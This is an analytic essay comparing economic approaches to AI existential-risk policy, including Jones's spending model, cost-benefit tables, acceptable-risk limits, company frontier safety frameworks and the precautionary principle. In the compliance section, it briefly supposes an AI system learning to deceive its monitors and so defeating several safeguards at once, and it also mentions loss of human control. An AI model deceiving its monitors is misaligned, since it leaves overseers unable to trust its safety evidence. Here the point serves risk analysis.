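| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

The best budget is lower than in the baseline if mitigation is either less or more effective. Less effective mitigation achieves too little per dollar to justify as much spending, while more effective mitigation removes most of the removable risk for less money.

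### When Jones would spend nothing

Because the true values are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, each using values drawn at random from ranges in which every value was equally likely. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the share of that risk that spending could remove from 0 to 100 percent, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period of danger from 5 to 20 years. Spending a year's GDP removed between 0 and 99 percent of the removable risk.

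The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the simulations and zero in 33.1 percent. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the best budget was zero in only 12.8 percent of the simulations. But the average of the best budgets from 10 million simulations is not necessarily the best choice for a government, which has to set one budget without knowing which simulation is closest to the truth.

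The zeros follow from a simple condition. Spending nothing is best if:

Share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes × years of spending × willingness to pay < 1

Willingness to pay here is the value of eliminating all the removable risk. In the baseline, that is 0.5 percent of 120 years of consumption, or 0.6 of a year's consumption. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the first dollar returns roughly $3 and is worth spending. If mitigation were only a fifth as effective, the left side would be 0.6, and the first dollar would return only about 60 cents. Later dollars would return even less, because the curve flattens as spending rises. The right budget is therefore zero if the danger is very small or if nobody knows how to reduce it.

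In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still says that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most cases. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts that at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now." In slides from August 2025, Jones concluded more modestly that spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. Actual spending worldwide was a little over $100 million in 2024, according to an estimate in DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a *New York Times* column.

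### Checking the baseline in dollars

Comparing the baseline's costs and benefits in dollars gives a very different answer. Jones doesn't report this calculation, but it uses only the paper's own figures. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP each year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers each person's chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The program therefore costs about four times what it is worth.

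A smaller program would also fail the cost-benefit test. The first dollar removes the most risk, and on Jones's curve even that dollar produces only about 40 cents of benefit.

The discrepancy seems to come from a mismatch of units. Jones uses a decade's GDP as one unit of income when he calculates how much safety the spending buys, but a single year's consumption as one unit when he values lives. Lives therefore count for about ten times too much relative to money. The slides from August 2025 use the same figures.

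Correcting the mismatch is equivalent to dividing the initial risk by ten in the formula, so the corrected answers follow from Jones's other results. A 1 percent risk gives the same answer as his 0.1 percent case, for which he recommends spending nothing. A 5 percent risk would justify spending 8.3 percent of GDP, and a 10 percent risk would justify 15.8 percent. Spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. By a rough recalculation, optimal spending would be zero in more than three-quarters of the simulations.

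A large budget could still be right for someone who puts the risk over the next decade at several percent. It is also quite plausible that early safety work is more productive than Jones's curve implies, in which case a small budget could be right at much lower risks. On that curve, spending $1 billion a year for ten years removes only about 0.012 percent of the risk, because the first billion dollars reduce it hardly more than the thousandth billion. If people adopt the cheapest and most effective AI safety measures first, as Mueller and Stewart thought they do with other protections, the first few billion dollars could easily pass a proportionality test that spending 15.8 percent of GDP fails.

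### What other economists questioned

All of these results depend on how much risk a dollar removes, which Jones assumed. The paper cites no evidence that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Drawing that share at random from 0 to 99 percent shows how much the results depend on it but doesn't make any value more likely to be true.

A commenter on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (a factor of more than a thousand) asked what Jones had assumed about this. The commenter added that many people who work on reducing AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. If some of them are right, part of the spending raises the risk, which Jones's curve doesn't allow for.

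Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised the same problem in his conference presentation, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025). He put two question marks beside the effectiveness of 0.01 in Jones's first estimate. With that figure, each person should spend about $1,000 a year. In the full model, the amount is nearly $14,000, mainly because the curve makes mitigation much more effective.

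Lashkari also asked what the money would buy. During the Covid-19 pandemic, which Jones uses as a comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. They knew what that involved, such as closed restaurants and canceled trips. The equivalent for AI is much less clear. Most of the proposals Lashkari considered would also affect how fast AI develops, whereas Jones's model assumes that mitigation is a separate purchase that leaves income growth unchanged. For comparison, Lashkari put all American investment in AI at about 1 percent of GDP, and spending on preventing climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 percent.

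The economist Joshua Gans argued in *i think we will be ok* that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, the main cost of mitigation is the delay rather than the research budget, and Jones's model leaves out that delay. His claim seems too strong, since researchers have changed how models behave by training them differently, but nobody has shown that such training would restrain a superintelligence.

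Lashkari was also concerned that the typical person in Jones's analysis chooses a budget only once, whereas a real government can adjust its spending as AI develops and it learns more about the danger. That favors starting with research that would show whether the risk is closer to 0.1 percent or 10 percent, because the answer determines whether a much larger budget makes sense.

### A tenth of the usual value of life

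In *Existential AI risk*, Judith Chevalier (2025) tested Jones's value of life against what governments actually spend on preventing extinction. She used asteroids as the example because they could also kill everyone and because one country's defenses protect all the others.

Chevalier estimates, generously, that the United States has spent $3 billion learning to detect and deflect asteroids. She guesses that this has halved the danger, lowering an American's chance of dying in an impact over ten years by about 12 in a million. In a population of 340 million, that would save roughly 4,100 lives in expectation, at a cost of about $750,000 per life. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million, ten times as much.

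Chevalier suggests that spending on asteroid defense may be low because people consider extinction less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths, or because they don't understand very small probabilities. Public opposition can't explain it. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60 percent of Americans said asteroid defense should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9 percent said NASA shouldn't do it.

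The $750,000 may also mean only that asteroid defense is a bargain. Buying a $20 smoke alarm doesn't mean someone values a life at only a few thousand dollars. The comparison is valid only if NASA could have bought more safety at the same price and chose not to, and Chevalier acknowledges that her estimate depends on this.

Her point about other countries is harder to answer. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defense as the United States, and other countries spend hardly anything, although they benefit too. With AI, other countries might let Americans pay for the research and also take more risks themselves. In that case, American spending would reduce the total risk by less than it reduces the risk from American companies.

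### How much risk Growiec and Prettner would accept

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask how much risk of extinction a planner who wants the best for humanity would accept in exchange for much faster growth.

Without the new technology, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. With it, AI takes over the main decisions in the economy and consumption grows by 30 percent a year, unless the AI's goals conflict with human survival, in which case everyone dies at once. The planner accepts the gamble if:

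(1 − risk of extinction) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI

In the main case, the planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year and accepts a risk of at most 0.28 percent. That is below the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38 percent, so the planner would not build the AI even if the superforecasters were right. If extinction were certain to follow, the planner would build the AI only if humanity had at least 196 years left.

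The limit of 0.28 percent depends heavily on γ, Jones's measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner set γ at 1.5. Their planner would accept a 45 percent risk with γ at 1, and about 0.001 percent with γ at 2. It is therefore surprising that Jones accepted a 4.9 percent risk in "The A.I. Dilemma" with γ at 2 and growth of only 10 percent. With those settings, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts less than 0.001 percent.

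Most of the gap comes from how good they assume life already is. In their model, life has no value at some minimum level of consumption. They don't say how far above it people are today, but their results fit a figure of about 47,000 times the minimum, which would make the minimum $1 a year if average consumption is $47,000. People that far above the minimum have almost everything money can give them, so growth adds very little and survival is nearly all that matters.

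In Growiec and Prettner's main case, a year of life is worth about 430 times what a person consumes in a year, compared with about six times in "The A.I. Dilemma". Using six in their formula would raise the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent, a calculation their paper does not include. The 0.28 percent limit is therefore much less cautious than it looks, and someone who uses ordinary government values for life has no reason to accept that limit.

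Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay to remove the risk. For this they set γ at 1, which they consider conservative because it makes money more valuable compared with survival. People would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption forever to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. They would give up at least 10 percent to avoid a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a 1 percent chance of extinction 50 years later.

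The 87.5 percent sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because these people live in an economy that grows by 30 percent a year. They would return to today's level of consumption in about seven years and then keep getting richer, so the sacrifice delays their gains by about seven years. In an economy growing by 2 percent a year, the delay would be much longer.

These figures also assume that the spending would eliminate the risk entirely. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in safety research, but their model includes neither a research program nor an estimate of how much one would reduce the risk. People might be willing to give up most of their consumption for complete safety, but that wouldn't justify paying for research that doesn't work.

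### Shulman and Thornley's government package

Shulman and Thornley come closest to an ordinary government cost-benefit analysis, because they start with a list of things to buy. They use a philosopher's published estimates of the risks over the next century: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. These imply a 1.85 percent chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade and about a 1 percent chance that the average American will die in one, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

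The measures they list would cost about $320 billion over the decade, which they round up to $400 billion.

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other defenses against pandemics | $176 billion |
| A national network that checks wastewater for new germs | $122 billion |
| Enforcing the treaty against biological weapons | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
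| AI safety and governance research | Up to $10 billion |

They assume that the whole package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, a reduction they value at $646 billion, or about 1.6 times the cost. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. If they also use a higher value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

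They support the 0.1-point figure with a thought experiment. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This claim is a judgment, like Jones's curve, though many readers will find it plausible. If the package lowered the risk by 0.06 points instead of 0.1, it would fail the cautious version of the test.

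The pandemic measures have much better support. They make up about 94 percent of the listed cost, and Shulman and Thornley show that they would pass a cost-benefit test even if they only prevented pandemics like Covid-19. Such a pandemic costs the United States about $16 trillion and seems to happen about once a century. Lowering its yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. Mueller and Stewart could have accepted this argument, because it relies on an observed frequency and an observed loss.

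AI research is only about 3 percent of the package, so a favorable result for the whole package is weak evidence that the research is worth funding. Shulman and Thornley don't test it separately, but doing so is straightforward. At their valuation, $10 billion of AI research breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points. In the thought experiment, the research would have to prevent a catastrophe in one world out of about 65,000. If the risk from AI is 10 percent over the century, the research would have to remove about 0.15 percent of the coming decade's risk.

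That is a much easier test to pass than Jones's, because it concerns a small budget. Shulman and Thornley also describe a hypothetical $1 trillion measure that would lower the risk by 0.1 points. It would be too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. Chevalier's evidence on asteroids suggests such a group would be hard to assemble.

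### Mueller and Stewart's formula applied to AI

No one seems to have published a version of Mueller and Stewart's break-even test for AI, so the figures in the next two tables are new calculations. They use the formula that Mueller and Stewart applied to homeland security.

The smallest loss is $200 billion, Mueller and Stewart's figure for 9/11. The next is $13 trillion, for 1.3 million deaths valued at $10 million each. Covid-19 killed about that many people in the United States. The largest is $3,400 trillion, for the deaths of all 340 million Americans at the same value per life. None of these figures includes deaths in other countries or future generations.

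One measure costs $1 billion a year, about as much as the AI research in Shulman and Thornley's package. The other costs $300 billion a year, or about 1 percent of GDP, which is the minimum Jones considers justified in most cases. The risk reductions of 10 percent and 0.1 percent are illustrative because nobody knows the real figures.

| Yearly cost | Risk reduction | $200 billion loss | $13 trillion loss | Loss of the whole US population |
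|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 1,300 years | 1 in 340,000 yearly chance |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 5 a year | 1 in 13 years | 1 in 3,400 yearly chance |
| $300 billion | 10% | 15 a year | About 1 in 4 years | About 1 in 1,100 yearly chance |
| $300 billion | 0.1% | 1,500 a year | 23 a year | About 1 in 11 yearly chance |

For example, a measure that costs $1 billion a year and removes 10 percent of the risk of a $200 billion loss saves, on average, $20 billion for each such loss that would otherwise have happened. It breaks even if one such loss would otherwise happen every 20 years.

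AI accidents on the scale of 9/11 can't justify spending $300 billion a year. Even if the spending reduced risk by 10 percent, 15 such accidents a year would have to happen without it. Losses comparable to the deaths from Covid-19 would have to happen about every four years without it. The case for spending that much therefore depends almost entirely on the risk of extinction, or of catastrophes that would kill a large part of the population. The case for a $1 billion measure doesn't depend on extinction if the measure works fairly well, because it would be justified if a single $200 billion loss would otherwise happen every 20 years.

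If the $300 billion removed only 0.1 percent of the risk, it would break even if the yearly chance of extinction were about 9 percent. At that rate, humanity would have a 60 percent chance of dying out within ten years. Anyone who believed the risk was that high would have good reason to look for a more effective way to spend the money.

Given a forecast of the risk, the same formula can also be used to calculate the risk reduction a measure needs to justify its cost. The next table shows the results for several of the median estimates from surveys and forecasting projects. The calculations assume that the risk is spread evenly over the years each estimate covers and that every catastrophe kills everyone. The second assumption overstates the loss in cases where people would survive but lose control of their future.

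| Whose estimate | Expected US loss per year | Risk reduction needed for $1 billion a year | Risk reduction needed for $300 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical group (0.12% by 2100) | $53 billion | 1.9% | Impossible |
| Superforecasters (0.38% by 2100) | $166 billion | 0.6% | Impossible |
| AI specialists (3% by 2100) | $1.3 trillion | 0.08% | 23% |
| AI researchers (5% in 100 years) | $1.7 trillion | 0.06% | 18% |
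| Worried group (20% by 2100) | $8.8 trillion | 0.01% | 3.4% |

On the skeptics' or superforecasters' estimates, spending $300 billion a year would fail the test even if it removed all of the risk, because it would cost more than the expected loss to Americans. A $1 billion measure could pass on every estimate in the table, and even on the skeptics' estimates it would need to remove only about 2 percent of the risk.

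On Jones's curve, which is one guess at how effective spending would be, the larger budget of $300 billion a year for a decade would remove about 3.5 percent of the risk. That reduction just passes the cost-benefit test on the worried group's estimate and fails on the others.

The timing of the risk could change these results. If most of the danger comes in the next ten years, the expected yearly loss is larger now and smaller later. If the superforecasters' entire 0.38 percent risk fell within the next decade, the expected loss would be about $1.3 trillion a year, and spending $300 billion a year could pass the cost-benefit test by removing 23 percent of that loss.

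### Whether the cautious assumptions are cautious

Mueller and Stewart chose assumptions that favored counterterrorism spending and found that it still failed a cost-benefit test. The economists who write about AI say they chose cautious assumptions, ones that count against safety spending, and found that it still passed. Their argument would be as persuasive as Mueller and Stewart's if all the important assumptions were cautious.

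Some of the assumptions in these calculations are conservative. Neither Jones nor Shulman and Thornley need to count future generations, and both use values of life below the Department of Transportation's current $14.2 million. Shulman and Thornley also use the highest discount rate that American regulators apply and assume that the government pays all the costs in advance.

Jones's 1 percent risk is higher than it looks because it covers only ten years. Spread evenly, it is 0.1 percent a year, about twice the rate implied by the AI researchers' median of 5 percent in a century and about 20 times the superforecasters' rate. It is low only for someone who expects most of the danger soon. Shulman and Thornley's 10 percent for AI over the next century is also well above most of the medians in the table.

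The assumptions about risk reduction vary the most. Shulman and Thornley suppose that $400 billion would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Jones's curve implies that the same spending would lower the risk it covers by only about 0.005 percentage points. The calculations cover different dangers, so the figures needn't match, but they differ by a factor of 20 and neither comes from a measurement. A critic could reasonably choose a figure far below both.

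Mueller and Stewart had an easier task because they credited security spending with nearly as much risk reduction as any defender could claim. Someone arguing for AI safety spending would have to assume a reduction so small that no skeptic could ask for a smaller one, but a skeptic could always argue that a measure does nothing or even increases the risk. It is more convincing to state the risk reduction at which a measure breaks even and then present the available evidence that the measure can achieve it. For $1 billion a year of research, even someone who accepts the skeptical group's estimate needs evidence of only a 2 percent reduction. Supporters of a $300 billion program who rely on the AI researchers' estimate need evidence of an 18 percent reduction.

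## Acceptable-risk limits and precaution as alternatives

A break-even calculation shows how much risk an AI safety measure would have to remove, but someone still has to judge whether it can remove that much. Other decision rules avoid that judgment. A regulator can limit how dangerous an activity may be, or can act against the worst possible outcome without estimating how likely it is. Mueller and Stewart also tested counterterrorism against risk limits, and they strongly opposed acting on worst cases.

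### Risks small enough to accept

An acceptable risk is a yearly chance of death so low that regulators usually see no need to reduce it further. In *Hardly Existential*, Mueller and Stewart (2010) found that regulators in several countries had used roughly similar limits. British and Japanese nuclear regulators, and planners of hazardous industry in New South Wales, Australia, all chose 1 in 1 million a year for people living nearby. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets reactor accidents raise people's existing risk of accidental death by no more than 0.1 percent, which comes to 1 in 2 million a year. In 132 decisions about cancer-causing substances, US federal agencies always acted when a person's yearly risk was above 1 in 700,000.

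| Yearly chance of death | Mueller and Stewart's category | How they would respond |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000, or perhaps 1 in 100,000 | Unacceptable | Give it the most attention and money |
| Between the other two ranges | Tolerable | Take only fairly inexpensive measures |
| Below 1 in 1 million or 1 in 2 million | Acceptable | Leave it alone unless a measure is remarkably cheap |

The upper limit has weaker support than the lower one. According to Mueller and Stewart, the Supreme Court found a yearly risk of 1 in 40,000 unacceptable in a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical in gasoline. Justice Stevens gave a 1 in 1,000 chance of death as an example of a risk that a reasonable person might consider significant. Spread over a 40-year career, that is 1 in 40,000 a year. But the Court struck down the benzene rule because the agency that issued it had not shown that the risk from benzene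 was significant.

Terrorism in the United States easily passes this test, with an annual risk of death of about 1 in 4 million. To reach 1 in 100,000, terrorists would have to carry out an attack like 9/11 at least once a year. Mueller and Stewart concluded in 2014 that expensive efforts to reduce the risk further were "scarcely justified." Their figure is for the risk with existing security in place, so the test supports their case against more spending better than it supports cuts. Someone who thinks security prevented many deaths can accept the figure and still oppose cuts.

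### The same limits applied to AI

These are new calculations that apply Mueller and Stewart's ranges to AI. Suppose AI has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction over the next 20 years. If that risk is spread evenly, each person has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying from it each year, five times the most lenient limit for an unacceptable risk. To meet the limit of 1 in 1 million per year, safety measures would have to cut the total risk over the 20 years to 0.002 percent or less, a reduction of at least 99.8 percent.

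The median estimates from surveys and forecasting projects can be converted in the same way, assuming that each catastrophe kills everyone.

| Whose estimate | Yearly chance of death for each person | Multiple of the 1 in 1 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group (20% by 2100) | 1 in 385 | 2,600 |
| AI researchers (5% in 100 years) | 1 in 2,000 | 500 |
| AI specialists (3% by 2100) | 1 in 2,600 | 380 |
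| Superforecasters (0.38% by 2100) | 1 in 20,000 | 50 |
| Skeptical group (0.12% by 2100) | 1 in 64,000 | 16 |

Even the skeptical group's estimate of the risk is above 1 in 100,000, so the risk is unacceptable under the stricter version of the upper limit. A regulator who enforced that limit would have to cut the risk by 36 percent, even if doing so cost $300 billion a year. On the same estimate, the cost-benefit test rejects any measure that costs that much.

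The two tests can also disagree in the other direction, when a risk is within the acceptable limit but a measure to reduce it passes the cost-benefit test. A nuclear plant with 100,000 neighbors that just meets the 1 in 1 million limit causes one expected death every ten years, which justifies almost no spending. An AI risk of the same size per person applies to everyone, so it would cause 340 expected deaths a year in the United States and about 8,000 worldwide. At $10 million per death, the U.S. loss alone would be $3.4 billion a year, and a $1 billion measure that removed a third of the risk would pass the cost-benefit test. Regulators chose these limits for hazards that threaten a small part of the population, so the limits are a poor guide to when an AI risk is too small to spend money on.

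### Deaths that come all at once

An individual limit also doesn't account for whether people die separately or together. Suppose each American has a 1 in 1 million chance of dying from some hazard in a given year. If the deaths are unrelated, about 340 people die every year and the country survives. If the hazard is a single event that would kill everyone, there is a 1 in 1 million chance each year that the whole population dies, and otherwise nobody does. Each person faces the same risk in both cases, but only the second could leave no one to recover, learn from the mistake or have children.

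Most people seem to consider deaths in a mass disaster worse than the same number of scattered deaths. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, give the example of a 1 percent yearly chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people. The expected toll is 5,000 deaths a year, but they think people might mind this risk more than 5,000 separate deaths, or perhaps even 50,000. They would add a "catastrophe premium" to the expected loss.

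Engineers already have stricter standards for structures whose failure would kill more people. The forum post *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists dozens of these standards. European building standards allow a yearly chance of failure of about 1 in 74,000 for a barn that people rarely enter, but only 1 in 10 million for a grandstand or concert hall. American rules for space launches cap the risk to the most endangered member of the public at 1 in 1 million per launch and set a separate limit for the public as a whole.

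One way to extend this practice is to hold expected deaths constant, so that an event that would kill ten times as many people must be ten times less likely. If a dam is allowed a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing 100 people, the equivalent yearly limit for killing all 8 billion people is 1 in 8 trillion. No one could show that any powerful technology meets that limit. The calculation is a good argument for making the limit stricter than 1 in 1 million, but it doesn't provide a usable limit.

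Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has proposed a limit between these extremes. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown is acceptable, the limit for extinction should be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow," which is consistent with an extinction risk of about 0.1 percent a year.

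Russell starts from a limit for nuclear meltdowns that is stricter than actual practice. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* gives targets for reactor core damage of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year, depending on the country. But his limit for extinction is only 10 to 100 times stricter than his limit for a meltdown, although extinction would kill far more than 100 times as many people. The extinction limit doesn't follow from the nuclear comparison, so it is best understood as a judgment about how careful to be.

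### Numerical limits for AI companies

Most AI companies set capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger extra safeguards when a model acquires them. One of OpenAI's is the ability to automate attacks on reasonably well-defended computer networks. A risk threshold directly states the highest acceptable likelihood of a given level of harm. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to use.

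*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing are allowed at most once in a billion flight hours. An AI capability threshold mainly shows that a harm is possible. It often leaves out how many people would try to cause it and how well their targets could defend themselves.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives the example that a company could instead promise at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It argues that regulators should set such limits through a democratic process, and observes that no AI developer had explicitly set one. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*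 (2025) gave the company no credit for a fully quantitative limit because it had not attached a probability. The California and New York laws similarly define a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, but don't set a maximum probability.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, show how a common limit might work for cyberattacks. For each type of attack they calculate:

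Expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, the expected harm rises to $225 million, so AI adds $125 million. They then adjust for how the company releases the model. If limiting it to vetted customers halved the exposure, the added harm would be $62.5 million.

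The method works best where past harms have been recorded. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, though the figure could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion. Many of their other inputs are illustrative values they chose themselves. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number. For AI that automates AI research, they abandoned expected harm and proposed a limit based on the speed of AI progress. The loss of human control, the harm that worries many people most, therefore has no limit of its own.

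Many companies instead judge a new model by how much risk it adds compared with some baseline, such as a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then grow unnoticed. If each new model is allowed to be 5 percent more dangerous than the last, the twentieth can be more than two and a half times as dangerous as the first. Total risk can also build up when a limit applies to each company separately, since a hundred companies that each meet a limit of 1 in 1 million can together create a risk of 1 in 10,000.

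### Checking compliance

The main objection to a numerical limit is that nobody could tell whether a company had met it. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
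| There should be a limit above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Reliable methods for estimating the risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| There should be a level below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release | 0.00 |

The experts wanted risk limits but didn't trust the risk estimates enough to enforce the limits automatically. They preferred that a company whose estimate exceeded the limit examine its system more closely before release.

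Showing from experience alone that a yearly risk is below 1 in 1 million would take about 3 million years without a catastrophe. Aviation engineers can't test their limit of one in a billion this way either, so they measure how often individual parts fail and multiply the probabilities. If four safeguards each fail once in 100 times, and their failures are unrelated, all four fail together once in 100 million times. But if an AI system could learn to deceive its monitors, that alone might defeat all four safeguards, and the true chance of all four failing could be close to 1 in 100. An auditor who checked every test result could still miss this error, because it lies in the assumption that the failures are unrelated.

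*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* warns that a limit could lead companies to produce "fake low probabilities" backed by clever experiments. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends wide safety margins to allow for errors in the estimates, but these guard against honest mistakes much better than against deliberate understatement. According to the columnist Tanit Koch, Russell wants developers to demonstrate before release that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold. With today's methods, this requirement could amount to a ban on the most capable systems.

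The objection is strongest when a company claims to be just below the limit, and it has little force when people at the company openly give estimates far above the limit. Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going really badly at 25 percent. If only a hundredth of that were the chance of extinction, spread over 20 years, each person's yearly risk would be 1 in 8,000, more than 100 times the acceptable limit. The objection is also no reason to prefer the cost-benefit test, which needs the same probability and several other uncertain numbers.

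### Precaution and the war in Iraq

The precautionary principle is meant for cases where no one can estimate the probability of harm well. In the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk.

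Jessica Stern, a terrorism scholar then at Harvard, and Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke, argue that the Bush administration applied the strong version of the precautionary principle to terrorism. Its 2002 security strategy called for action against threats before they had fully formed, and American officials said Saddam Hussein had to prove that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Stern and Wiener also point out that the left tends to favor precaution against pollution and oppose it in national security, while the right tends to do the opposite.

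Stern and Wiener accept that a small chance of an enormous attack can justify an expensive response. They object that the administration looked only at the risk it wanted to reduce. They would compare:

Reduction in the target risk + side benefits, with costs + new risks

The Iraq war may not have reduced the risk it targeted at all, because investigators found no weapons of mass destruction after the invasion. One prewar forecast estimated that the war would cost $125 billion and cause 35,000 deaths over 30 years. A later study estimated that it had already cost $268 billion and caused 32,000 deaths within two or three years. The occupation may also have helped al-Qaeda recruit, so a war meant to prevent terrorism could have increased it.

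Stern and Wiener acknowledge that their analysis was partly hindsight, but the lesson doesn't depend on how the war turned out. Journalists and politicians argued over whether the weapons existed, as if that would settle whether to invade. If the weapons had existed, the war could still have done more harm than good, and a measure can be worthwhile even when nobody is sure the threat is real. People make the same mistake when they argue about whether the danger from AI is "real". Even if it is, a pause could make things worse by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

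To catch such mistakes in advance, Stern and Wiener proposed that experts in a White House office review major counterterrorism measures, much as the White House already reviewed health and environmental rules. Other governments or the UN Security Council could have similar offices. The existing regulatory review would not cover a treaty to slow down AI, even though such a treaty could have much larger side effects than a licensing rule. Stern and Wiener's proposal is therefore most relevant to the most drastic measures. A review would work only if it came early enough to change the decision and officials were willing to hear that a popular measure might backfire.

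### When to guard against the worst case

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who described probability neglect, doesn't reject worst-case reasoning entirely. In *Maximin* (2020), he examines the rule of choosing whichever policy has the least bad worst outcome. He considers it a terrible general rule for regulators, but thinks it can be attractive under any of four conditions:

1. The worst case is very bad and not especially unlikely.
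2. The worst case is very unlikely, but so bad that its expected loss exceeds the cost of preventing it.
3. The distribution is fat-tailed.
4. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes at all.

Cost-benefit analysis may already support acting under the first two conditions, so the rule matters most when the tail is fat or the probabilities are unknown. Even then, Sunstein sees a difficulty if preventing the worst case would be very expensive or mean giving up very large gains. He adds that a new technology may offer a small or unknown chance of a "miracle," the opposite of a catastrophe.

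By these standards, there is a good case for funding AI safety research as a precaution, because it costs little and sacrifices almost no other benefits. The case for a long pause is much weaker, because a pause might delay extraordinary benefits. Sunstein's last condition also creates a problem for people who dismiss every estimate of extinction risk as meaningless. If nobody can assign a probability, they can't use cost-benefit analysis to reject a precaution, and guarding against the worst case may make sense.

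Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, objects that worst cases can support opposite policies, and gives examples from war and air travel. If America didn't invade Iraq, Saddam Hussein might use nuclear weapons, but if it did, the war might spread across the Middle East. When a volcano in Iceland filled the sky with ash, planes might crash if they flew, but patients might die waiting for transplant organs if they didn't. Schneier thinks anyone who proposes a change should have to justify it.

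Both sides of the AI debate can use worst-case reasoning. Supporters of a pause can point to a superintelligence that kills everyone, and opponents can point to a dictatorship that builds one during the pause. Schneier's rule about who should justify a change doesn't help much here, because building a superintelligence and banning one would both be enormous changes. Comparing worst cases is more useful when one of them is permanent, as extinction would be, whereas a pause can be ended.

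### The value of waiting

If harm is irreversible, waiting can be better than acting even when acting passes a cost-benefit test. Suppose a new technology would produce $1 trillion in benefits if it is safe, but has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case it would do $5 trillion of permanent damage. Suppose also that a year's delay would cost 5 percent of the benefits but reveal whether the technology is dangerous. The expected gains are:

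Adopt now: 0.9 × $1 trillion − 0.1 × $5 trillion = $400 billion

Wait a year, then adopt only if safe: 0.9 × $950 billion = $855 billion

Adopting now passes the test, but waiting is worth more than twice as much. Adopting now would be the better choice if people could switch off a dangerous technology after it had done $200 billion of damage, because it would then be worth $880 billion, slightly more than waiting. It would also be better if people learned nothing during the year, because they would face the same gamble a year later with smaller benefits.

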